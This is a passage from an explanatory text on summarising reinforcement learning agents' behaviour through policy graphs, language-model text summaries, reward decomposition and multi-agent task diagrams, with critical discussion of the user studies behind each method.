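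In one state, for example, the cook is already holding a dish but tries to pick up an onion 20 per cent of the time, which has no effect, and moves right the other 80 per cent. The greedy graph always moves right, so it never wastes that step and performs better than the original agent. But it describes that agent less accurately, because it leaves out the attempts to pick up an onion.

In two of the five kitchens, the greedy graphs consistently scored higher than the agents they were meant to explain. In another kitchen, the greedy graphs failed, while the stochastic graph scored almost as well as the original agent. Domenech i Vila and colleagues recommend the stochastic version for explanations. They also found that in a kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the graph did well only if its predicates included the partner's position.

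Policy graphs can also answer questions that clips can't, such as why the agent didn't move up. A program finds similar states in which the agent does move up and lists how they differ from the current one. In one example, a cook holding a dish went left, but in a similar state where the closest soup was above it, it went up. A reader may conclude that the cook was heading for the soup. Domenech i Vila and colleagues concede that such a list is arguably not an explanation in itself, and that they couldn't always work out the reason for an action from it.

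### A policy described in prose

SySLLM replaces the clips with a written description of the agent. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present the latest version, which works as follows:

1. It runs the agent and translates each observation and action into text. In the experiments, hand-written rules produced captions such as which object is in front of the agent and what it does next.
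2. It gives these captions to a language model, with a description of the task and instructions to summarise the policy. If the captions are too long, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries.
3. It generates several summaries and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers.
4. It ranks the summaries by their distance from the average of these lists and keeps the one in the middle. Summaries close to the average tend to be general, while distant ones contain more details that apply only to particular situations.

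Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to describe nine agents. Seven were in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, and two were in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. One MiniGrid agent could see only a three-by-three area. According to its summary, the agent follows the wall on its right, goes forward until it meets an obstacle, and reacts only to nearby objects.

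Six graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning checked the descriptions of eight agents. For each agent they evaluated, they watched a two-minute video and wrote their own summary, following the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into individual claims. *Recall* is the share of the students' claims that also appear in the model's summary, and *precision* is the share of the model's claims that the students accept. A partial match counts as half.

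Average recall was 0.840 and average precision 0.839. Recall for individual agents ranged from 0.687 to 0.931, and precision from 0.769 to 0.929. The paper concludes that both were consistently above 0.8, but five of the 16 averages in its table are below 0.8. All the experts who judged one agent rejected the claim that it often checks for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles.

These scores measure agreement with people who had seen two minutes of video. A claim that fits the video may still be false of the agent's other episodes. Admoni and colleagues also compare some claims with performance statistics, but the statistics don't always test the claims. For example, they cite the agent's 93 per cent success rate and short episodes as support for the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. An agent that sometimes went to a more distant key might do nearly as well.

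### What people gained from the text

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare SySLLM's text summaries with video summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on all eight measures, and 75.5 per cent preferred it. The average preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the text.

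The other task tested whether people could recognise an agent. Each participant saw either text or video summaries and had to choose the matching agent from three 20-second clips. They did this for a competent agent, a random one and the short-sighted one. Both groups did better than chance, and they did not differ significantly for any agent. In the 2025 version of the paper, Admoni and colleagues report p-values of 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39, with odds ratios of 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither format was consistently ahead. In the latest version, they also describe the differences as not significant.

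For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than people who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. A fluent description may make people feel they understand an agent better than they do. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model had access only to the captions and the task description, not the network, so any reason it gave was an inference from behaviour, as a viewer's would be.

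SySLLM finds patterns for viewers, and it can draw on 50 episodes instead of a few clips. But its summaries make general claims, which can be false. A clip of an agent walking round a pool of lava shows something that happened, while the sentence "the agent consistently avoids lava" also covers episodes that nobody has seen, and a single counterexample would refute it.

Such a text isn't a complete surrogate either, because it doesn't give an action for every state. "Turns towards the nearest key or door" predicts a good deal when a key is in view. "Moderate combat engagement", from one of the Crafter summaries, predicts almost nothing about what the agent will do when a zombie appears. Researchers can't calculate the text's fidelity until they turn its claims into definite predictions, and vague claims are hard to refute.

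A language model's summary can also reflect what games are usually about. For the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, a model given captions from the training levels would probably write that the agent was trying to reach the coin. A human viewer might make the same mistake, but readers of the summary could take it for a finding.

In the 2025 version, Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each claim, partly to reduce invented content. The clips would help readers see what a claim means and would expose claims with no support. But a clip that fits a claim doesn't show that the claim holds generally. A program that searched the recordings for counterexamples, such as the agent walking away from the nearest key, would test the claim more rigorously.

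### Adding the agent's expected rewards

Another way to extend a summary is to show what the agent expected to gain in each scene. *Reward decomposition* divides the Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a kind of reward, such as speed or safety. For example, if leaving the highway has a Q-value of −10, −9 of that might be for time and −1 for the risk of a collision. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) shows these parts as bars below a picture of the scene.

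Unlike a surrogate's rules, the bars come from the agent's own calculations, because the agent adds up the parts to choose its action. However, the agent must learn a separate Q-function for each kind of reward during training, so the bars cannot simply be added to a network trained without these Q-functions.

Septon and colleagues tested four explanations, which differed in whether they included bars and whether their scenes were chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or at random from the agent's recordings. People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw still pictures, because changing bars are hard to read in a video. After screening, 127 participants remained for a highway simulator and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. They were asked which of two rewards an agent prioritised, or whether it gave them equal priority.

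The bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS scenes without bars were significantly better than random scenes only in Ms. Pac-Man. When people had the bars, the program's method of choosing scenes made no significant difference overall.

The combination looked more useful when an agent had only a slight preference. The table shows how often people recognised such a preference in two agents: a car that gained 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and a Pac-Man agent that preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

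| Explanation | Car: speeding up over changing lanes | Pac-Man: blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

These differences are only suggestive. None of the explanations of the Pac-Man agent was better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three possible answers.

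The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to compare the agent's priorities, which the bars display almost directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers used both the agents' actions and their Q-values to decide which answers were correct. The study shows that people can read the bars, but not that the bars help them predict what the agent will do. People with bars answered better than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

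The bars show the agent's predictions, which may be wrong. This could be an advantage. If a car hasn't learned to avoid hitting pedestrians, its bars would show almost no expected loss for driving on at a busy crossing, and an inspector could see the fault before an accident. But the summary would have to include the crossing, and HIGHLIGHTS would tend to leave it out.

### Summaries of a team

Separate summaries of each agent don't show how a team of agents cooperates. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, address this for teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. They draw a Hasse diagram, a chart of tasks in which an arrow means one task came before another.

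Suppose one robot clears debris and then helps put out a fire, while another rescues a patient and then helps with the same fire. The diagram has one node for the fire, labelled with both robots, with arrows to it from the debris and patient nodes. No arrow connects the debris and patient nodes, because the robots have no shared clock and nobody knows which task came first.

Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks in the order they occurred. It records one episode and doesn't describe others, so it is closer to a clip than to a surrogate. It omits how the agents moved but makes cooperation much easier to see.

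For comparison, they adapted CAPS by drawing a separate graph for each agent. In a search-and-rescue scenario with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams averaged eight nodes, while the graphs had 534. But each diagram covers one episode and the graphs cover 100, so the diagrams for all 100 episodes would have about 800 nodes in total.

Someone therefore has to choose which episodes to show, as with any summary. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but all 100 diagrams in this scenario were different, so none was more frequent than the others.

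In their first user study, 20 people used both methods and answered six questions with each, such as which robots were most likely to do a task and whether one task always had to come before another. They got 4.25 right on average with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. Participants read a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans, rather than the diagrams themselves. Part of the benefit may come from this layout. The separate graphs also highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, which don't necessarily occur together.

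Boggess and colleagues also generate written answers to questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" An answer might be that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be. The program uses "may" when the recordings don't make the order of the tasks clear. In a study with 21 people, participants made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with answers combined from the separate graphs, which left out the uncertain conditions.

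The word "may" shows uncertainty, which neither a decision tree nor a SySLLM summary does reliably. But "must" is still a generalisation from recorded episodes, so it may have rare exceptions. An answer can also be too cautious to be useful. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers contained 153 conditions that might matter and none that were certain to.
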